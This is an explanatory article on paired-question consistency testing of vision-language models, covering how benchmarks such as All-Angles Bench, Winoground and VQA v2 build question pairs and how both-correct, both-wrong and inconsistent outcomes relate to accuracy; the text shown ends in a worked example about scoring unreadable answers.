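# Paired-question consistency testing of vision-language models: both-correct, both-wrong and inconsistent outcomes

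## Why ask a model the same visual question twice?

A paired-question test evaluates AI systems that answer questions about images. The tester asks two versions of one question, perhaps with the photographs reordered or the sentence reworded, and records whether the system gets both right, both wrong, or only one right. Researchers use the method because an ordinary test score counts a lucky guess the same as a well-grounded answer.

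The systems under test are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call them multimodal large language models. The task is visual question answering. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed its open-ended form, in which the system receives an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and has to supply the answer.

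Open-ended answers need careful scoring because "tan" and "off-white" can both be right answers to the same question. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to every question. A reply received full credit if at least three people had given it, and a third of the credit if only one had. Their multiple-choice version offered 18 candidate answers per question. Some were wrong answers from people who had not seen the image, included so that common sense alone would not be enough to pick the right one.

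Many later benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an answer key) use simpler formats. A multiple-choice question might have three options, one of them correct, and a yes/no question has two. In both formats, the model earns one point or none. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that mix up people or objects across photographs. It uses yes/no questions to check whether a model links a description to the right person or view, and multiple-choice questions to check whether it can tell the right description from plausible wrong ones. The evaluation also shuffles the options, so a model that tends to choose the first one gains no advantage.

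### What a single score leaves open

Single-question accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when each is scored alone. Blind guessing earns about 33% on three-option questions and 50% on yes/no questions. Suppose a model works out 40% of a three-option test and guesses the rest. It will get about a third of the remaining 60% right by luck, which brings its accuracy to about 60%. A tester who knows that the model guesses this way can correct the average for it, but can't tell from the score which correct answers were lucky guesses.

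A tester shows a model two photographs of one dining room, one taken from the doorway and the other from the window opposite, and asks whether the room holds three, four or five chairs. Each photograph shows three chairs, but two chairs appear in both, so the answer is four. The model picks four and is marked correct. It may have matched the chairs across the two views, which is what the tester hoped to measure. It may also have guessed, or picked four because dining tables often come with four chairs, regardless of the photographs.

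Models rely on such habits often enough to distort benchmark scores. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that, without the images, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used and knowledge-heavy benchmark. *MIRAGE* (2026) likewise found that models scored highly on visual benchmarks with no image supplied, and that they reasoned about images they had not been given. It concludes that current tests often cannot show whether a model used the image, but does not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

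When a question involves several photographs, a model has more ways to answer correctly for the wrong reason. *SSMNBench* (2026) argues that a single overall accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that combines the views from one that relies on a single informative view. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) notes that a model can solve some multi-view questions by treating each picture separately and applying a simple rule to the results. For example, if the two dining-room photographs had no chairs in common, a model could get the correct total by counting three chairs in each and adding them.

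Higher scores change the size of the difficulty but do not remove it. A survey of published results, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), lists 88.8% on MMMU for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest score it found. GPT-4o's 52.3% without images comes from a different model, so subtracting it from 88.8% does not show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends on vision. But models have clearly improved at combining views. On one task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026) that supplies three two-dimensional views, GPT-4o scored about 20% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 84%. Failure rates from a few years ago may therefore not apply to current models.

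The tester asks the dining room question again, swapping the two photographs and reshuffling the options. The original version is the primary question, and the new one is the paired question. Four is still the right answer. If the model picks four both times, the pair counts as both correct (CC). If it picks four only once, the pair is inconsistent (IC). If it is wrong both times, the pair counts as both wrong (WW), whether its answers match, such as five and five, or differ, such as three and five.

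The inconsistent result shows that whatever produced the right answer in one version failed to carry over to the other, since the room did not change. The single score could not show this. Two correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a pure guesser would get both right one time in nine, and a model that says four for any dining table would pass every time. The tester can catch the second habit by using a pair in which the correct answer changes, for instance by editing a chair out of the room. Research on paired visual questions began with such pairs.

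### From balanced images to three outcomes

*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) used yes/no questions about clipart scenes. In the existing dataset, answering "yes" to everything was right 68% of the time, and a neural network given only the question was right more than 78% of the time. So the researchers paid crowd workers to change each scene as little as possible until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. A pair then counted as correct only if the model answered correctly for both scenes.

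Their best model scored 74.65% on single questions and 34.73% on pairs. A model without access to the image necessarily scores zero on pairs, since it gives both scenes the same reply. The more telling comparison concerns models that had learned from the original, lopsided data. On single questions from the balanced set, a text-only network scored 65.98% and a network that also received the image scored 65.89%. The latter got just 3.20% of pairs right, so it was making very little use of the picture. (The single-question figures are somewhat flattering, because they include partial credit where human answers differed, and the pair test left out scenes on which people disagreed with the intended answer.)

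Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, applied the idea to photographs and created the dataset now known as VQA v2. Their worst example of a shortcut was questions beginning "Do you see a...", where answering "yes" without looking at the picture scored 87%. Photographs are harder to edit than clipart, so workers looked through 24 similar pictures for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For 22% of the questions they found none, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one. Even so, the best of the tested systems, trained on the old data, fell from 60.36% on the old test questions to 54.22% on the balanced ones. Balancing made shortcuts less effective on average, but Goyal and colleagues still scored each question singly, so the benchmark scores did not show whether a model had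 answered correctly for both pictures in a pair.

In 2019 two groups kept the image the same and changed the wording of the question. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people write three rewordings of each of 40,504 questions, all with the same answer as the original. MUTAN, a system of the time, scored 59.08% on the original questions and 46.87% on the rewordings. It gave an acceptable answer to all four versions of 32.76% of the questions.

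Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, allowed the correct answers to differ as long as the questions concerned the same visible fact. They observed that a model might answer "red" when asked the color of a balloon, then "no" when asked whether the balloon is red. On human-written sets of related questions, a standard model got 60.03% of the individual questions right but only 26.13% of the sets entirely right. Part of that gap arises because getting every question in a set right is harder than getting one right, even for a model with no special trouble with consistency. The same applies to the four versions in the rewording test.

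The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older language test, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, enough to change what a pronoun refers to. Research on the challenge had found that scoring the paired sentences separately overstates performance. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) then applied the design to images. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. One caption might put a tree inside a shopping cart, and the other the cart inside the tree. The models tested rate how well a caption fits a picture, and earn a point only if they rate the right caption higher for both pictures. Random ratings would earn 25%. The best model got 38%, and human raters 89.5%.

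The strictest Winoground score also requires the right picture for each caption, so both correct matches must outrank both mismatches. Random ratings meet this condition one time in six (16.67%), and no model reached that rate. *NaturalBench* (2024) later applied a similar design to 10,000 human-checked question-and-image samples, pairing each question with two natural images that call for different answers. It found that models often chose the same answer regardless of the image.

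These scores mostly rewarded complete success and grouped all other outcomes together. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separated partial failure from total failure. It has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, with several related questions per image, such as whether the left segment is longer than the right one, shorter, or equal. A model is correct on an image if it gets all the questions right, wrong if it gets none right, and inconsistent if it gets only some right. The stated purpose was to "make sure questions are not answered based on random guesses". This is nearly the three-way scheme of the paired test, except that the unit is an image with about three questions on average.

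*Seeing from Another Perspective*, by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (April 2025), introduced the version with strict pairs and the labels CC, WW and IC as part of its All-Angles Bench. The benchmark contains over 2,100 human-annotated questions and answers about 90 real scenes, each seen from several viewpoints. Its six kinds of task range from counting people or objects to working out where the cameras stood. Each paired question keeps the content of the primary question but changes the wording or the order of the views. A later benchmark, *OneScene-Bench* (October 2026), devotes 300 of its 1,300 questions to consistency across views.

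### The claim behind the second question

Yeh and colleagues introduced their pairs to better evaluate "whether models truly possess multi-view capabilities". The argument is that a correct answer may not reflect an understanding of the scene if the model gets the question wrong after a reordering or rewording. This is plausible, but the count of inconsistent pairs does not prove it, because inconsistent answers can have other causes. The second version might be harder or ambiguous, or the model might give varying answers even to the identical question.

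People also fail paired items, for reasons that have little to do with eyesight or comprehension. One Winoground caption reads "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them". One picture shows a child looking at people through a magnifying glass, and the other shows a child who only holds one while looking. All ten crowd workers accepted the caption for both pictures, missing the distinction being tested. Thrush and colleagues suspected the presentation was to blame, because the workers saw only one picture and one caption at a time. They expected much better scores from people who could see both pictures and both captions together.

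Inferring understanding from consistent answers is even less reliable. The model that always says four is perfectly consistent about dining rooms. Only pairs whose correct answers differ reveal the problem, so what a pass shows depends a good deal on how the tester built the pair.

The test also has a more practical justification, which doesn't depend on any view about understanding. Shah and colleagues considered visually impaired people who rely on these systems, and pointed out that different users will phrase the same query differently. If two phrasings with the same correct answer get different answers, at least one is wrong, and someone who asks only once has no way of noticing.

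## How is a pair built, and what must stay the same?

Yeh and colleagues took the 90 scenes of All-Angles Bench from Ego-Exo4D and EgoHumans, two collections of multi-camera footage. In each scene, at least three cameras film people playing basketball, cooking, assembling Lego or making music. The researchers had GPT-4o draft three-option questions for the six tasks.

For five of the tasks, GPT-4o drafted three questions per scene:

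- Counting: how many people or objects the whole scene contains.
- Attribute identification: which person or object in one view is the same as one described in another.
- Relative distance: in which of two views something is closer to the camera.
- Relative direction: which way someone faces in one view, given which way they face in another.
- Object manipulation: how a movement described in one view would look from another.

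The sixth task, camera pose estimation, has one question per scene. The model has to work out the order of the cameras around the scene.

Eight annotators then checked the drafts against the photographs. They removed invalid questions, corrected wording and options, and determined the one correct answer to each remaining question. One draft described "the man with black pant" in View 1, who starts walking "toward the view". The annotators mentioned his dark red shirt to distinguish him from other people, and replaced "the view" with the position of the View 1 camera. In other drafts, GPT-4o had offered "facing the right side" and "facing the stove" as separate options when both described the same direction.

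After making these corrections, Yeh and colleagues created the pairs by rewording a question, swapping the views named in it (View 1 for View 2), or reversing a direction, such as replacing "left" with "right". People then checked that the two versions agreed geometrically and removed pairs that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The team left counting questions out of the pairing, although a tester could pair them by reordering the photographs, as in the dining-room example.

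### How many pairs there are

The finished benchmark has 2,132 questions. According to the April 2025 version of the paper, 85.3% of questions have a counterpart, which would make about 910 pairs. In the version published in March 2026, Yeh and colleagues apply the same percentage to "relevant" questions. If "relevant" means all except counting questions, there are about 800 pairs.

Both versions show the split between primary and paired questions in a bar chart, without exact figures for each task. The data card for the public release of *All-Angles Bench* gives no counts either. But each entry has a pair_idx field containing its partner's number, so anyone who downloads the file can count the pairs.

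The published task shares allow a rough estimate of how many questions were kept. The last column below gives the values expected if every draft passed and every non-counting draft also gained a partner.

| Task | Share of questions | Approximate number | Number if nothing had been dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 23.2% | 495 | 540 |
| Object manipulation | 22.3% | 475 | 540 |
| Attribute identification | 18.0% | 384 | 540 |
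| Relative direction | 16.5% | 352 | 540 |
| Counting | 11.8% | 252 | 270 |
| Camera pose estimation | 8.3% | 177 | 180 |

Annotators kept nearly all the camera pose estimation questions but rejected about a third of the relative direction questions. These shares don't show whether they rejected the drafts or their partners. In Yeh and colleagues' sample pairs, distance and camera pose questions change by a single word, such as "closer" to "farther". Attribute and direction questions, which had the most rejections, change by swapping the views. One possible explanation is that a swapped question is harder to get right than a reversed word.

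### The yellow hoodie and the green scissors

Yeh and colleagues use the example of a man in a yellow hoodie to explain view swapping. The tester points him out in View 1 and asks the model to find him in View 2. In the paired question, the tester points him out in View 2 and asks the model to find him in View 1. Both questions are about the same man, but the correct options differ because each describes him as he appears in a different photograph.

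A printed sample from a soccer scene shows such options. The primary question mentions a person in View 2 who is balancing a ball on his foot, and the model has to find him in View 1. The answer is the person in the white T-shirt. The paired question mentions the person in the white T-shirt in View 1, and the answer is the person balancing the ball. Each question contains the answer to the other, so a tester has to ask them in separate conversations, or the model could copy the second answer from the first question.

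The relative-direction sample is similar. Its primary question states that some green scissors point toward the camera in View 3 and asks whether they point left, right or toward the camera in View 4. The paired question states that they point left in View 4 and asks for their direction in View 3. The correct answer is "left" for the primary question and "toward the camera" for the paired one.

The model is meant to work out where the two cameras stand and rotate the scissors' stated direction accordingly. But it can also ignore the stated direction, find the green scissors in the photograph it is asked about, and read their direction from the image. This shortcut works well when the object is easy to see and badly when it isn't, and visibility can differ between the two photographs.

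The order of the options matters too. In another printed pair, a woman faces away from the camera in View 1 and toward it in View 3. The correct answer is option C in both versions, so a model that always picks the last option would be scored as both correct. The sample for camera pose estimation has the same weakness. Its primary question lists three clockwise orders, and its paired question lists the counterclockwise reverse of each under the same letter. A model that always picks the same letter can never be inconsistent on that pair. Shuffling the options separately for each version would remove the problem.

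### Same answer, mirrored answer, changed answer

Pairs differ in how the second correct answer relates to the first, and this determines which bad habits they can expose.

In a same-answer pair, a model should give the same answer to both versions. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) built closely matched pairs of this kind to study in-context learning, in which a model must infer a rule from a few solved examples. A program first fixes a sequence of shapes and its answer. If the hidden rule is "pick the second of five", the sequence pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle has the answer "heart". The program then produces a text version, which lists the names, and an image version, which shows the shapes. Both carry the same identifier, so the researchers can check that the examples, their order and the answers match.

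A model with one fixed answer can pass such a pair, like the one that says four for every dining table.

In a mirrored pair, the second answer follows from the first by a known rule. In one All-Angles sample, the primary question is whether a white milk jug on a kitchen counter is closer to the camera in View 1 or View 3, and the paired question is in which of the two views it is farther away. The correct answer to the paired question is the other view, unless the distances are equal, in which case the answer stays the same.

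A model that overlooks the change from "closer" to "farther" will give the same answer to both versions. If the distances differ, it will get exactly one version right if it names a view, or both wrong if it picks "equal". A model that judges distance perfectly but misses the changed word would therefore be inconsistent on every pair with unequal distances. Its inconsistency rate would suggest a severe failure of spatial reasoning, even though the model had only misread the question.

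In a changed-answer pair, the tester edits the image or the question so that the old answer becomes wrong. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* uses two questions for each of two views, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. The no-questions mention things that are present in the photographs, so detecting an object is not enough to answer them. For instance, if a woman holds a racket and a man beside her holds a ball, a tester could ask whether the woman holds the ball. A model that always says "yes" gets exactly one question in each pair right, so every pair is inconsistent.

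View-swapped pairs like the one with the hoodie don't fit neatly into any of these kinds. The two answers describe the same man differently, and no general rule turns "the man by the bin" into "the man on the left", so the scorer needs a separate human-checked answer for each version.

### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Yeh and colleagues call the paired questions "semantically equivalent", and their interpretation of inconsistent answers depends on this claim. If the questions are only related, a model that answers inconsistently may be able to do one task and not the other.

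One way to check the claim is to compare what a person would need to find out from the photographs if they saw only one of the questions. In both versions of the milk jug question, the person estimates two distances and compares them, and only the last step, choosing the larger or the smaller, differs. The same is true of clockwise and counterclockwise camera orders. "Semantically equivalent" is a little loose here, since the correct answers differ, but anyone who knows one answer can state the other without looking again.

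The two versions of the soccer question require different work. In one, the person answering starts from the man balancing the ball and chooses between three people in View 1. In the other, they start from the person in the white T-shirt and choose between three people in View 2. The wrong options are different people seen from a different angle, and one set may be much easier to rule out. Similarly, people can often translate a word between French and English in one direction but not the other, even though both directions use the same dictionary entry.

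So view-swapped questions are better described as two recognition tasks about one fact. Yeh and colleagues also use the more careful phrase "preserving the core visual correspondence", which fits these pairs well. An inconsistent result still shows that the model can't reliably connect the two views in both directions, but the correct answer wasn't necessarily a guess, because one photograph may have been harder to read.

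Some object-manipulation pairs are further from equivalence. In one sample, the primary question is how the green scissors would move in View 2 if someone moved them closer to the View 1 camera. In the paired question, someone moves them away from the View 3 camera. These are the same movement only if the two cameras are on opposite sides of the scissors. If the cameras are at right angles, the movements differ, and the second answer can't be derived from the first by reversing a word. The answer key may well be correct for both questions, but the pair tests two separate geometry problems.

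### When one version is harder

Even in a correctly built pair, one question can be harder than the other. A human evaluator got one question wrong about a man in a blue T-shirt in a bicycle repair shop. The question states that he faces right in View 2 and asks which way he faces in View 4, where a repair stand partly hides him. The evaluator answered that he faces the camera, but according to the answer key he faces right, which a careful look at View 2 makes clear.

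If a tester swaps the views, the new question states the direction that is hard to see and asks about View 2, where the man is in plain sight. Many models could probably answer this version from View 2 alone. A model that gets this version right and the original wrong may have read a clear photograph correctly and an obstructed one incorrectly, as the evaluator did. Someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the model's understanding was unstable.

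There is a simple limit on how much inconsistency unequal difficulty must cause. Let p₁ be the share of primary questions a model gets right, and p₂ the share of their paired questions. Pairs with both answers correct contribute equally to each share, so the difference comes entirely from inconsistent pairs:

p₁ − p₂ = (share with only the primary correct) − (share with only the paired correct)

The inconsistency rate is the sum of those two shares, so it can't be smaller than the gap between p₁ and p₂. If a model gets 70% of primary questions and 50% of paired questions right, at least 20% of pairs are inconsistent. This holds even if the model never guesses and always gives the same answer to a repeated question.

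TwinICL shows that such gaps can be large even when the content is exactly the same. With 16 solved examples, the six models that Xue and colleagues tested did better on text than on images by 12 to 29 percentage points, with an average of 20. If the text and image versions were scored as pairs, that average gap would mean that at least a fifth of the pairs were inconsistent on average. The gap isn't a flaw in their design, since they wanted to measure it, but it shows that a matching answer key doesn't make two versions equally hard. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately lets readers see a systematic difference. Even if the two shares are equal, the questions within each pair may differ in difficulty, because pairs with a harder primary question can cancel out pairs with a harder paired question.

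For some questions in *SSMNBench*, annotators mark one view from which a person could definitely answer. For the others, they mark the smallest set of two or more views that a person needs. At least three people annotate each type of question. If both halves of a swapped pair had labels like these, a tester could separate out the pairs in which one half needs a single clear photograph and the other needs two.

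### Vague options and wrong keys

Another question that misled an evaluator was whether a woman is closer to the camera in View 1, closer in View 3, or at "nearly equal" distances in both. The evaluator chose View 1. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of perspective and call "nearly equal" the "more reasonable choice" because the woman stands approximately midway between the cameras. They may be right, but the question doesn't define how similar the distances must be to count as "nearly equal". Other distance questions in the benchmark offer the stricter option "equal" instead.

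A vague option such as "nearly equal" is especially harmful in a pair. Suppose the woman is slightly closer to the View 1 camera. A model could reasonably answer "View 1" to the first version and "nearly equal" to the second. If the key is "View 1" and then "View 3", or "nearly equal" both times, the model gets only one version right and is scored as inconsistent, even though its estimate of the distances might not have changed.

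The effect of an answer-key error depends on how the tester wrote the keys. Suppose a model always answers correctly and 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. If errors in the two keys of a pair are independent, exactly one key is wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of pairs, and the model is scored as inconsistent on those pairs. If the tester derived the second key from the first by a mirroring rule, a wrong first key makes the second wrong too, so the model is never scored as inconsistent but is scored as both wrong on 5% of pairs.

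### What checking by hand catches

The available figures mostly concern earlier stages, so they give little indication of how often finished pairs contain such faults. GPT-4o's instructions allowed for 270 counting questions and about 252 remain, which suggests that annotators rejected roughly 7% of the drafts outright. This doesn't include drafts that they corrected and kept. Similarly, the 85.3% of All-Angles questions with a counterpart reflects how many pairs passed the final check, but is little guide to how many errors the check missed.

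The best figure for how often pairs fail in a finished set comes from Goyal and colleagues' balanced photographs, about 9% of which did not change the answer as intended. The resulting pairs accidentally have the same answer twice, so a model that ignores the picture can pass them and look slightly better than it should.

Several newer benchmarks use more layers of review. For *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests models on pairs of images with misleading visual content, three trained experts wrote the questions. Other experts then checked that each image pair showed the intended kind of misleading content, that the question was unambiguous and that the answer was correct. Finally, the first author removed any remaining ambiguous cases. In *OneScene-Bench*, a model helps to find suitable images, but every question follows a fixed template written by people, and people verify every annotation. Templates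 make accidental changes of meaning less likely, but they also reduce variety in the wording of the questions.

Review can also change what a benchmark measures. The reviewers for *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* removed trivially easy items as well as items with incorrect content. Removing easy items makes the test harder and leaves more room to tell good models apart, but models will probably fail more often on the remaining items than on the questions people ordinarily ask about photographs.

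## How are the three outcomes counted?

To count the outcomes, a tester marks each answer right or wrong against its own key and sorts the pairs into a two-by-two table. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs with these results:

| | Paired question right | Paired question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary question right | 70 | 38 | 108 |
| Primary question wrong | 22 | 70 | 92 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

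In the labels used by Yeh and colleagues, 70 pairs (35%) are CC, 70 (35%) are WW, and the 60 (30%) in the two cells with one right answer are IC. The totals show that the model answered 54% of the primary questions and 46% of the paired ones correctly, an average of 50%.

Combining the two inconsistent cells hides which question the model got right. Here the model gets only the primary question right in 38 pairs ("primary only") and only the paired question right in 22 ("paired only"). The paired questions may be harder, although it takes a significance test to tell whether a split of 38 to 22 is more than chance.

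Earlier work on visual questions counted these cells separately. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, paired a question that needs some reasoning, such as whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, with a simpler one about what is visible, such as whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. If a system gets the ripeness right but the color wrong, it probably used a shortcut or was right by chance. A system that gets only the color right has identified the relevant visual detail but failed to draw the correct conclusion from it. Two versions of the same question don't differ this much in kind, but separate counts still show which version the system gets wrong.

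### What the inconsistency rate adds to accuracy

Let CC, IC and WW now stand for shares of all pairs, and let a be the average of the two single-question accuracies. Every pair has exactly one outcome, so

CC + IC + WW = 1

A CC pair contributes two right answers out of two, and an IC pair contributes one out of two. This gives

a = CC + IC/2

Rearranging the two equations gives the other shares:

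CC = a − IC/2

WW = 1 − a − IC/2

In the example, CC is 50% − 15% = 35%, and WW is also 35%. We can calculate both shares from the accuracy and the inconsistency rate, so the CC share adds no information to those two numbers.

The equations also imply that if two models have the same accuracy, the one with the lower inconsistency rate gets more pairs entirely right and more entirely wrong, both by the same amount. For example, if another model also averages 50% but is inconsistent on only 10% of pairs, it must have 45% CC and 45% WW.

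Neither CC nor WW can be negative, so IC can be at most twice the smaller of a and 1 − a. For example, a model with either 90% or 10% accuracy can be inconsistent on at most 20% of pairs. A low inconsistency rate could therefore come from a very good model or a very bad one.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, provide a real case. Their benchmark tests everyday cultural knowledge with four-option questions. One version names something, such as a food, and asks which region it belongs to. The other shows a picture in place of the name. They report the accuracy on each version and the share of pairs with both answers right, which is enough to calculate the rest:

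| Model | Right on text version | Right on picture version | CC | IC | WW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 92.0% | 60.8% | 33.7% | 5.5% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 52.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 49.4% | 46.0% | 24.9% | 45.6% | 29.5% |

PaliGemma2's inconsistency rate is slightly lower than GPT-4o's, but PaliGemma2 gets both versions of a question wrong about five times as often. Ranking the models by inconsistency alone would therefore put PaliGemma2 first, even though it is much weaker.

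GPT-4o's inconsistent pairs are also split very unevenly, with only the picture version right in 31.2% of all pairs and only the text version right in 2.5%. Tan and colleagues suggest that pictures carry extra cultural cues. They generated the pictures with an AI model whose instructions included the region, so the background or style of some pictures may reveal the answer. If so, most of GPT-4o's inconsistency would come from the picture version being easier.

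These calculations work only if the accuracy and the outcomes cover the same questions. Yeh and colleagues' chart for All-Angles Bench shows IC for each task but merges CC and WW into one bar. A reader can separate them only approximately from the published task accuracies, because those accuracies also include unpaired questions.

### Correct answers and matching answers

The three outcomes depend on whether each answer is correct, not on whether the two answers match. In the dining-room example, a model that answers three chairs and then five gives contradictory answers, but the pair is counted as WW because both are wrong.

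If all 200 pairs in the example have the same right answer in both versions, the model's answers must conflict in the 60 inconsistent pairs. They may also conflict in some or all of the 70 WW pairs. The model therefore contradicts itself on between 30% and 65% of pairs. A tester can't work out the exact figure from the table and would have to check the model's answers.

When both yes/no questions in a pair have the same right answer, two wrong answers always match because each question has only one wrong answer. The pair is therefore inconsistent exactly when the model's answers differ. If the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, matching answers mean that exactly one is right, and differing answers mean that both are right or both are wrong.

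For mirrored pairs, the useful test is whether the two answers are compatible. If a model's answers place the milk jug closer to the camera in View 1 and farther away in View 3, they are compatible, even if the reverse is true and both are wrong. If both answers are View 1, they contradict each other, but the pair counts as WW rather than inconsistent if the distances are equal, because both answers are then wrong.

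The published names for these measures can be misleading. In *MIBench* (2026), "consistency" means making the same choice for every variation of the input, so a model that repeats one wrong answer is perfectly consistent. Tan and colleagues include a column that is supposed to show how often a model's predictions on the text and picture versions matched. But for every model, the figure equals CC plus WW, apart from rounding. If the column counted matching predictions, PaliGemma2 would have had to choose the same wrong region twice in every one of its roughly 6,500 WW pairs. This is very unlikely with three wrong options per question, so the column almost certainly shows how often both answers were right or both were wrong.

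The distinction matters when trying to make a model more consistent. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) points out that at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but that a method can remove the contradiction by changing the right one. If a method did this to all 60 inconsistent pairs in the example, the inconsistency rate would fall from 30% to zero, but WW would rise to 65% and accuracy would drop from 50% to 35%.

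### How often does a right answer fail on its pair?

The counts can be used to estimate how likely a model is to get one version of a question wrong when it gets the other right. In the example, the model answers 108 primary questions correctly but gets the paired version of 38 of them wrong (35%). It answers 92 paired questions correctly but gets the primary version of 22 of them wrong (24%).

The inconsistency rate is 30% because the denominator is all 200 pairs, including the 70 in which the model got both answers wrong. For both directions together, the chance that a right answer has a wrong partner is IC/(2a), where IC is the inconsistency rate and a is the accuracy. This is also 30% in the example, but only because the accuracy is 50%. Two models with the same inconsistency rate can differ in how dependable their right answers are. If both are inconsistent on 15% of pairs, about 8%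 of right answers have a wrong partner in a model with 90% accuracy, compared with 37.5% in a model with 20% accuracy.

Selvaraju and colleagues define "consistency" as the share of correctly answered reasoning questions for which the model also answers the paired simpler question correctly. *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (2020) uses the same formula. Pythia, a leading system from 2018, scored 71.73%, so it got the simpler question wrong for 28.27% of the reasoning questions it answered correctly. Its inconsistency rate over all pairs was 37.13%.

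The choice of measure can also change how large an improvement looks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained Pythia to attend to the same parts of the image for both questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.05% | 53.90% |
| Only the reasoning question right | 19.73% | 16.24% |
| Only the simpler question right | 17.40% | 19.34% |
| Both wrong | 12.83% | 10.52% |
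| "Consistency" as they define it | 71.73% | 76.84% |
| Inconsistency rate (IC) | 37.13% | 35.58% |

The system improved by about five points on the paper's measure, but its inconsistency rate fell by only about one and a half. Its accuracy on the simpler questions rose from 67.45% to 73.24%, while its accuracy on the reasoning questions barely changed. The paper's measure leaves out pairs in which only the simpler question was answered correctly, and the share of those pairs rose. The training therefore made a correct answer to a reasoning question more trustworthy, but did much less to reduce inconsistency between the two kinds of answer.

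### Groups of three or more questions

Some benchmarks link more than two questions and give credit only if the model gets all of them right. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes 2,138 questions from three existing benchmarks and adds two human-written questions to each, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed to solve the problem. For example, a question about the size of an angle might come with one about the number of triangles in the figure and another about the relevant formula.

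Their main score, Genuine Accuracy, is the share of these triplets with all three answers right. It is the equivalent of the CC share for pairs. The results date from 2024, so they don't describe current models:

| | Average accuracy | Genuine Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.26% | 30.06% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.55% | 31.16% |
| Graduate students | 80.28% | 62.89% |
| Random guessing | 29.01% | 2.54% |

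GPT-4o loses about 33 points between the two scores, and the students lose about 17. A model with a 63% chance of answering each of three unrelated questions correctly would get all three right only about 25% of the time, so GPT-4o's drop doesn't by itself show that it reasons incoherently.

Huang and colleagues also report a "Consistency Gap", the accuracy on the original question minus Genuine Accuracy. This is the share of triplets in which the model gets the original question right but misses at least one of the others, so it corresponds to the "primary only" cell for pairs. On the MMMU triplets, the gap was about 30 points for GPT-4o and 11 for the students.

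The identities for pairs don't fully apply to triplets, which can have zero, one, two or three right answers. Accuracy and one other number no longer determine the share of each outcome. From GPT-4o's two scores, we can work out only that it got all three questions wrong in between zero and about a fifth of triplets. A single "inconsistent" category is also less informative for triplets, because it covers both one right answer and two. HallusionBench has this problem because it groups several questions about each image.

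Scores that require every answer to be right also depend on the size of the group. A model with 90% accuracy must get at least 80% of pairs entirely right, but only at least 70% of triplets and 60% of groups of four. It therefore makes little sense to compare Genuine Accuracy with a CC share from a test that uses pairs.

All-or-nothing scoring is still in use. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark about scenes with mirrors, asks three linked questions about the visibility of each object and gives credit only if all three answers are right. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) allows partial credit in groups of four questions. For groups that test one ability in several ways, the score is the square of the fraction answered correctly, so two right answers out of four earn a quarter of the credit. For groups that follow a chain of reasoning, only the right answers before the first mistake count. Gemini-3-Pro,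 the best model in the benchmark's April 2026 results, had an average accuracy of 66.1% and a group score of 49.4. Human experts had 94.9% and 90.7.

If the square rule were applied to pairs, an inconsistent pair would get a quarter of the credit, compared with half under average accuracy and none under the CC share. The model with 200 pairs would score 42.5%, halfway between its accuracy of 50% and its CC share of 35%.

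*Video-MME-v2* also divides the group score by average accuracy and treats the result as a sign of robustness. Gemini-3-Pro gets 74.7%, and the much weaker LLaVA-Video-7B gets 40.4%. But this ratio rises with accuracy even if the answers in a group are unrelated. Under the square rule, unrelated answers would produce ratios of about 75% and 43% at the two models' average accuracies. So I think the difference between their ratios mostly reflects their difference in average accuracy.

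### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, or reply in a form that the scoring program can't parse. Yeh and colleagues use a second model to extract the chosen letter from each reply. They instruct it to return "None" if the reply picks no option or says that none of them is correct. "None" can't match any answer key, so these replies presumably count as wrong.

Benchmarks commonly count missing or unreadable answers as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this for refusals too, so that every model's score covers the same questions. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) counts empty and unreadable answers as wrong but leaves out the under 0.5% of cases in which the judging model's verdict was uncertain.

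In a paired test, one refusal can turn what would have been a CC pair into an IC pair, and two can turn it into a WW pair. Suppose that in 10 of the 38 "primary only" pairs, the paired answer was unreadable, and that 10 of the 70 WW pairs also contain an unreadable answer. If the tester drops these 20 pairs, 180 remain:

| | Unreadable answers count as wrong | Pairs with unreadable answers dropped |
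|---|---|---|
| Both correct (CC) | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| Inconsistent (IC) | 30.0% | 27.8% |
| Both wrong (WW) | 35.0% | 33.3% |
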